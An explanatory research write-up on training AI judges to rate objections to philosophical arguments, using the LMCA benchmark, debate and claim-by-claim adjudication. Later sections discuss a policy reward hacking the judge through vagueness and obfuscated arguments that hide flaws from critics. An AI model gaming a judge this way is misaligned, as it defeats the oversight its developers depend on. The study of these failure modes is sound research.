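Deliberative credit assignment still needs a correct answer to decide which traces to reward. Nobody has an answer key for whether utilitarianism is the best moral theory or whether a language model is conscious. On such questions, a critic has no outcome reward to supplement, so the whole training signal has to come from judgements about arguments.

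### Conceptual questions

Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, call a question conceptual if nobody has realistic access to the true answer or a widely accepted method for finding it, but people can still make progress by considering and debating arguments. Most philosophical questions fit this definition, but whether the Riemann hypothesis is true and whether a chemical causes cancer do not. Many topics include both conceptual and non-conceptual questions. In the study of voting, for example, whether a set of axioms is consistent is a mathematical question, while which properties a voting rule should have is a conceptual one.

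The cycle-lane question is also only partly factual. Trip counts would settle the risk per trip, but not whether "more dangerous" should mean a higher risk per trip or more injuries in the town as a whole.

Forecasts about the distant future are hard to check, but developers can at least practise on short-range or old forecasts, which they can grade. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic and writes about AI alignment, points out that philosophy, and especially ethics, never provides this kind of empirical feedback. A consensus among philosophers is a poor substitute because it may be wrong.

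### Rating objections instead of conclusions

Cooper and colleagues work without an answer key by rating arguments rather than conclusions. They claim that people agree more easily about the quality of an argument than about a conclusion, especially when they see the argument in context and judge one aspect of it at a time. As evidence, they note that both sides of the big debates in philosophy often agree on which arguments are important, even though few of those debates have been settled.

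They illustrate this with utilitarianism, roughly the view that the right action is the one that does the most good overall. Suppose Alice proposes it and Bob has two objections. The first is that our moral intuitions seem to depend on more than consequences, as in the trolley problem, where saving several people means causing the death of one. The second is that the theory struggles when the amounts of good are infinite. How much force each objection has depends on what Alice has already written:

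| What Alice's text covers | Trolley objection | Infinity objection |
|---|---|---|
| Neither point | Sensible, and the more central of the two | Sensible, less central, but hard to dispute |
| It limits the theory to finite cases | Still sensible | Nearly irrelevant |
| It discusses the theory's counterintuitive verdicts | Weak, unless Bob adds something new | Still sensible |

People who disagree about utilitarianism could agree on most of this table. The table also shows why a critic looking for ignored counter-arguments has to read the whole text first.

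The next step in the debate is harder to rate. If Alice replies that intuitions about trolleys are unreliable, a rater has to decide how much such intuitions should count, which is much of what the two sides disagree about. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that some positions rest entirely on a contested claim, such as that God exists, and that rating a critique of that claim means taking a side. They also claim that evaluating arguments helps people reach better conclusions. This claim is plausible but untested, and it is hard to test without an answer key.

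### The dataset

The 2025 paper describes 951 rated critiques of 442 position texts, on subjects such as AI safety, decision theory, ethics and politics. About half of the critiques came from language models. Many of the positions came from books, magazines, blogs and online forums. Human experts scored each critique from 0 to 1 on seven scales:

| Scale | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Centrality | How much the position would suffer if the claims under attack were false |
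| Strength | How far the critique refutes those claims |
| Correctness | What share of the critique is true |
| Clarity | Whether a reader who makes an effort can pin down what it means |
| Dead weight | How much of it is irrelevant material |
| Single issue | Whether it sticks to one issue |
| Overall | How good it is, all things considered |

A critique's centrality times its strength gives how much it refutes the position. Suppose a position gives two independent reasons for a conclusion, each with a 50% chance of being true, and either one would be enough. The conclusion then has a 75% chance of being true. Disproving one reason would lower that to 50%, a third less, so a critique that attacks only this reason has a centrality of 1/3. If the critique halves the chance that the reason is true, its strength is 0.5 and the product is 1/6. The conclusion's probability also falls by a sixth,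 from 75% to 62.5%.

Raters often can't tell whether a critique makes a weak attack on a central claim or a strong attack on a minor one. Cooper and colleagues therefore compare scores using only the product of centrality and strength. Critiques that would fit any text score badly. For example, merely stating that the position doesn't justify its claims should generally score zero for strength.

The scales cover most of what a critic must judge when it reports an ignored counter-argument, but they don't cover whether a competent reader would readily raise the objection. Raters are instructed not to lower an objection's score because they had already thought of it. A judge trained on these ratings could therefore learn to recognise a strong objection without learning to tell whether missing it was careless.

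### A failed objection that a model rated 0.9

One position in the dataset is an attempt to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises. The first premise is that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline. The second is that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true. It follows that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

One critique objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three experts gave it overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05, because the premise only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes. Someone who rejects every moral claim could still accept that premise. Another critique objects that the second premise implies a moral claim. If all of her beliefs are true, then people ought to do whatever she believes they ought to do. The experts gave this critique 0.95, 1 and 1.

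Claude Opus 4 rated the failed objection 0.9. It wrote that the premise describes a belief. This is why the objection fails, but the critic concluded that the belief's content brings in a moral claim anyway. It therefore ignored a counter-argument in its own text.

Cooper and colleagues chose this case because it was one of the model's largest errors, but they call it a fairly typical failure, in which a model reaches a wrong conclusion without much thought. Worked examples in the prompt made models reason more thoroughly and avoid some of these errors. If the 0.9 had been used as a reward, a policy that wrote the failed objection could have gained at most 0.1 more by finding the right one.

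### How well models rate objections

To score a model, Cooper and colleagues compare its overall ratings of two critiques of the same position with an expert's. If the expert's ratings are *r* and the model's are *r̂*, and the expert prefers critique *i* to critique *j*, the error on that pair is

$$\text{error} = \begin{cases} 0 & \hat r_i > \hat r_j \\ (r_i - r_j)/2 & \hat r_i = \hat r_j \\ r_i - r_j & \hat r_i < \hat r_j \end{cases}$$

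They average the errors over the pairs for each position, then over positions. Ranking the two Aunt Dahlia critiques in the wrong order gives an error of about 1 on that pair, while swapping two critiques rated 0.45 and 0.43 gives an error of only 0.02.

In September 2025, GPT-5 had the lowest error, 0.080, compared with 0.173 for random ratings. Random ratings get half of the comparisons wrong on average, so GPT-5 got about 23% wrong, weighting each comparison by the gap between the expert's ratings. Two small models did no better than chance.

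Extra thinking made little consistent difference. In ten comparisons between a model with thinking and the same or a closely related model without it, thinking lowered the error in six, raised it in three and left it unchanged in one, with an average reduction of about 0.001. But the prompt asked every model to think step by step, so the models without thinking also reasoned in writing. Cooper and colleagues suspect that developers train thinking mostly on mathematics and code, and that it doesn't carry over to conceptual questions.

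The dataset has since grown into a benchmark called LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation), with 1,461 critiques of 560 positions. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI benchmarks, reports that a model's score is 100 times the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts' average ratings. Because experts disagree, even a perfect judge would score about 85.

*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) combines LMCA with a test of logical consistency and a test of decision theory. As of August 2026, Claude Opus 5 led the combined index with 73.6, against an estimated ceiling of 91. LMCA makes up 60% of the index, so Opus 5 must have scored at least 56 on it, even if it scored 100 on both other tests. The best models on LMCA were still well below its ceiling of 85, but the team loosely expects models to start approaching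 it in about a year.

Judges have therefore improved since GPT-5, though the change of metric makes it hard to tell by how much. The finding about thinking is less certain now. The index can't test it, because every model ran at its highest effort setting. In a small separate test, reported in *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, Claude Opus 4.8 had a ranking error of 0.050 when it wrote out its reasoning and 0.065 when it gave only a number. For the smaller Qwen 3.6-27B, the errors were 0.100 and 0.108. These results show that some reasoning helps a strong judge, whereas the 2025 comparison tested whether *more* reasoning helps. Nobody appears to have repeated that comparison with current models.

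### Training a judge on the ratings

The small test was preparation for a larger experiment, in which the LMCA team wanted to train a judge on the expert ratings. Most of those ratings came without written reasoning that a model could imitate, so the team had Qwen 3.6-27B give its rating as a single digit from 0 to 9, with no reasoning. The judge's score is the average of the ten digits, weighted by the probability the model gives to each.

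Training only on that average would have a flaw. A model that put half its probability on 0 and half on 9 would have the same average as one that was confident of a middling score. The team instead trained the model to match a bell curve centred on the expert's rating *s*, expressed on the same scale as the digits *d*:

$$q(d) \propto \exp\left(-\frac{(d-s)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

A near miss then costs much less than a large one, which suits ratings that are themselves uncertain.

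They split the critiques into training and test sets in five ways. For each split, they trained a small set of added weights for three passes through the training set, which in one case had 343 critiques. The ranking error on unseen critiques fell for all five splits. On average, training closed about half the gap between the original Qwen model and Opus 4.8, and the trained judge often matched Claude Sonnet 4.5. All five splits drew on the same pool of critiques, so the five results are not independent.

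In a follow-up on one division, longer training helped much more:

| Ranking error on unseen critiques | Before training | 3 passes | 12 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.111 | 0.076 | 0.053 |
| Mandarin translations | 0.098 | 0.084 | 0.055 |

The 12-pass judge was trained on only 262 critiques, because the team set some aside for validation. It halved the original error, which suggests that the model already had much of the ability and needed only a modest number of examples to use it.

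Most of the gain came from weak critiques, which are mostly written by models. The next table covers critiques that the expert rated 0.1 or lower in one test set.

| Who wrote the weak critique | Number | Average score before training | Scored 0.9 or higher before training | Scored 0.9 or higher after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model | 58 | 0.72 | 29% | 0% |
| A person | 42 | 0.62 | 10% | 0% |

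Part of this change could come from the judge marking everything lower, since the average expert rating in the original dataset was only a little over 0.3. But lowering every score equally would not change the rankings, which also improved.

The judge may also have learned to distrust the style of language models. This would be easy to learn from the dataset, because its model-written critiques are disproportionately weak, while the researchers' own long critiques are almost always strong. The original model's high scores could also reflect how the team chose the critiques. They used model judges to help select the model-written ones, and deliberately included some that those judges overrated.

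To test whether the trained judge relied on style, the team rewrote the critiques and rated them again. The judge's scores hardly changed and it kept its advantage over the original model, so it had not just memorised wording. On the Mandarin translations, it did worse than the original model in two of the five divisions, though the longer training run suggests that this was partly because training had stopped too early.

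The rewriting test can't rule out that a judge relies on cues that survive a rewrite, as the team acknowledges. The original model overrated fluent nonsense, yet its scores also barely changed when the wording did. If the rewrites were as fluent as the originals, a judge that relied on fluency would have passed. A harder test would separate style from quality by putting strong objections into clumsy prose and weak ones into polished prose.

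### What is missing before the judge can serve as a reward

The trained judge rates another model's objections to conceptual arguments, roughly as DeepSeek's meta-verifier does for proofs. It can't find objections itself or tell the policy what to revise. Developers could combine it with a critic that writes several objections to the policy's answer, then lower the policy's reward by the highest rating among them. This combination is a proposal, not a published method.

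Taking the highest rating would also select the judge's worst overestimate. The original Qwen model rated 29% of the weak model-written critiques 0.9 or higher. If its errors were independent, at least one of five weak objections to a sound answer would get such a rating 82% of the time. The trained judge made no such error in 58 cases, but its true error rate could still be as high as 5%. With five objections each, up to 23% of sound answers would then have at least one weak objection rated that high. The rates might be lower with ordinary critiques, since the team chose some of these because they were easy to overrate.

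The policy could also make its answer harder to attack without improving it. When a position is ambiguous, raters are instructed to rely mainly on the plausible reading that is worst for the critique. This is sensible for grading critics, but it would reward a policy for vagueness, because a critic can find little to refute in a claim like "the lanes may have altered the pattern of risk." Developers would also need to score the answer's clarity.

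Nobody has yet reported training a policy against this judge. The team expects reward hacking to be a major challenge.

**Experts disagree about some objections.** In one test, four experts rated all 52 critiques and two more rated some of them. The raters then discussed their differences for seven to eight hours and revised their scores. The table shows how far ratings were from the final average, measured as a weighted error across the scales.

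| Ratings | Average distance from the experts' final average |
|---|---|
| Experts before discussion | 0.081 to 0.127 |
| Experts after discussion | 0.058 to 0.069 |
| GPT-5 | 0.169 |

Most large disagreements came from different readings of the text or different views on how much detail a critique needs, and discussion resolved nearly all of them. The comparison slightly favours the experts because their own ratings are part of the average.

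Three disagreements remained large. One was over a critique of the position that lack of money doesn't limit freedom, because only interference by other people does. The critique compares a person born without legs with a person whose government removes their legs at birth. Its objection is that it's odd to call only the second unfree to walk. The four overall ratings were 0.35, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.78, depending on how compelling the rater found the comparison.

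Another example was about a proposal to make every residential district match the country's ethnic proportions. The critique was that people have a right to choose where they live, and its ratings ranged from 0.13 to 0.70. The raters disagreed about whether anyone making the proposal would already have considered that objection. Checking whether a trace has dealt with an objection requires a critic to make a similar judgment, so labels for ignored counter-arguments would probably be noisy too.

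**The pool of raters is small.** Emery Cooper rated 946 of the original 951 critiques and 1,445 of the 1,461 in LMCA, so a judge trained on these ratings mostly learns to predict one person's opinion. That opinion is well tested. *Conceptual reasoning dataset v0.1 available* reports that three other raters had each checked more than 100 critiques by the first release. But the main raters work together, and people from other philosophical traditions might agree with them less. Carlsmith suggests that some philosophy, particularly ethics, may have no objectively correct method. If so, developers would have to choose whose judgement to train on, even with more raters.

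Adding raters is also slow. A short critique takes 5 to 15 minutes to rate, so at ten minutes each, rating everything in LMCA once more would take about 240 hours. Outsiders can't easily check the existing ratings because the dataset is available only on request. Those with access have used it as a test. For example, *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) used it as one of its checks for side effects of training a model to avoid risk.

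### Arguments too tangled to refute

A judge can rate an objection only if somebody has found one. In 2020 Beth Barnes described the obfuscated arguments problem, in which a wrong conclusion rests on so many plausible steps that an honest opponent can't find the flaw. Suppose an argument needs 50 independent steps to be true, and each one looks 98% likely. Any single step would seem sound on its own, but the chance that all 50 are true is only 36%.

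An honest critic might suspect that an argument is flawed without being able to locate the flaw. Under the LMCA instructions, a critique that said only this would receive a very low score, because critiques have to name a specific flaw. Cooper and colleagues consider the problem at least as relevant in philosophy as elsewhere, and included the clarity scale partly to address it. But that scale applies to critiques, and it gives full marks to dense text if the meaning is precise, so an argument with 50 precise steps could still contain a flaw that is hard to find.

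### Debate

In debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two models argue against each other and a judge picks the winner. The game is zero-sum, so each model has a reason to raise the strongest objection to the other's case. Debate could therefore bring out contrary evidence that models tend not to look for on their own. It might also have helped with the Aunt Dahlia example, where a defender could have argued that the first premise was only a report of a belief.

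The evidence in favour comes from theory and from questions with known answers. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proved that, for a broad class of problems, a judge with limited computing power can settle a dispute between two stronger systems even if it couldn't solve the problem itself. In an experiment published in 2024, Khan and colleagues reported that debating with more persuasive models leads to more truthful answers.

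Neither result shows that debate works on conceptual questions. Experimenters can measure whether a judge picked the true side only when they know which side is true. On other questions, training rewards whatever convinces the judge, which can include tangled arguments. Kim and Torr warn that models with similar training can also reinforce each other's errors when they debate. Cooper and colleagues still see value in the approach because they see few alternatives in philosophy apart from not using AI at all.

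### Claim-by-claim adjudication

Judging is easier when the judge rules on one alleged error at a time. Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in mathematics in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*. A critic has to name a specific fault in an answer and supply evidence that a judge can check locally, such as a counterexample or an invalid step. The answer's author can defend it, with up to five turns for each side. A panel of other models then rules on the claim, and people decide if the panel isn't unanimous. An answer is accepted if no claim against it succeeds.

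Eight models wrote 352 questions and produced 2,464 answers to each other's questions. The human rulings took about 90 hours. The resulting ranking matched the models' results in mathematics competitions fairly well, with rank correlations of 0.82 to 0.85. When weak models such as GPT-3.5 replaced the human adjudicators, the ranking hardly changed. This is encouraging for oversight of stronger models, but a ranking of eight models with very different abilities can stay nearly the same even if many rulings are wrong.

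A further check used GPT-5.4 as a stand-in for the truth. The models' critiques were right 88% to 96% of the time, while the accuracy of their answers ranged from 16% to 99%. So a model that often fails to solve a problem can still be a useful critic of other solutions.

An answer that survives may still be wrong. Marro and colleagues found that 4.2% of pairs of surviving answers to the same question contradicted each other. At least one answer in each of those pairs must be wrong, and the figure misses pairs in which both answers share an error. The method also fails when an argument is so tangled that no critic can find the bad step.

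This method would suit some faults in conceptual arguments. For example, whether the first premise about Aunt Dahlia is a moral claim is a narrow question, which a judge can settle by asking whether someone who rejects all moral claims could accept the premise. The method suits omissions less well, since the nearest category in the protocol is a claim that the answer asserts something important without justification. A critic could use that category against the cycle-lane answer.

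Marro and colleagues leave open whether the method works for ethical reasoning, and caution against using it where errors have no local evidence. The LMCA raters' discussions offer some indirect support, since experts who disagreed could usually settle it by pointing to something specific that one of them had missed. Marro and colleagues' protocol doesn't count disputes that the adjudicators can't resolve towards the ranking. A training run could drop such disputes too, but the model would then learn nothing from objections that depend on intuition, such as the comparison between the two people without legs.
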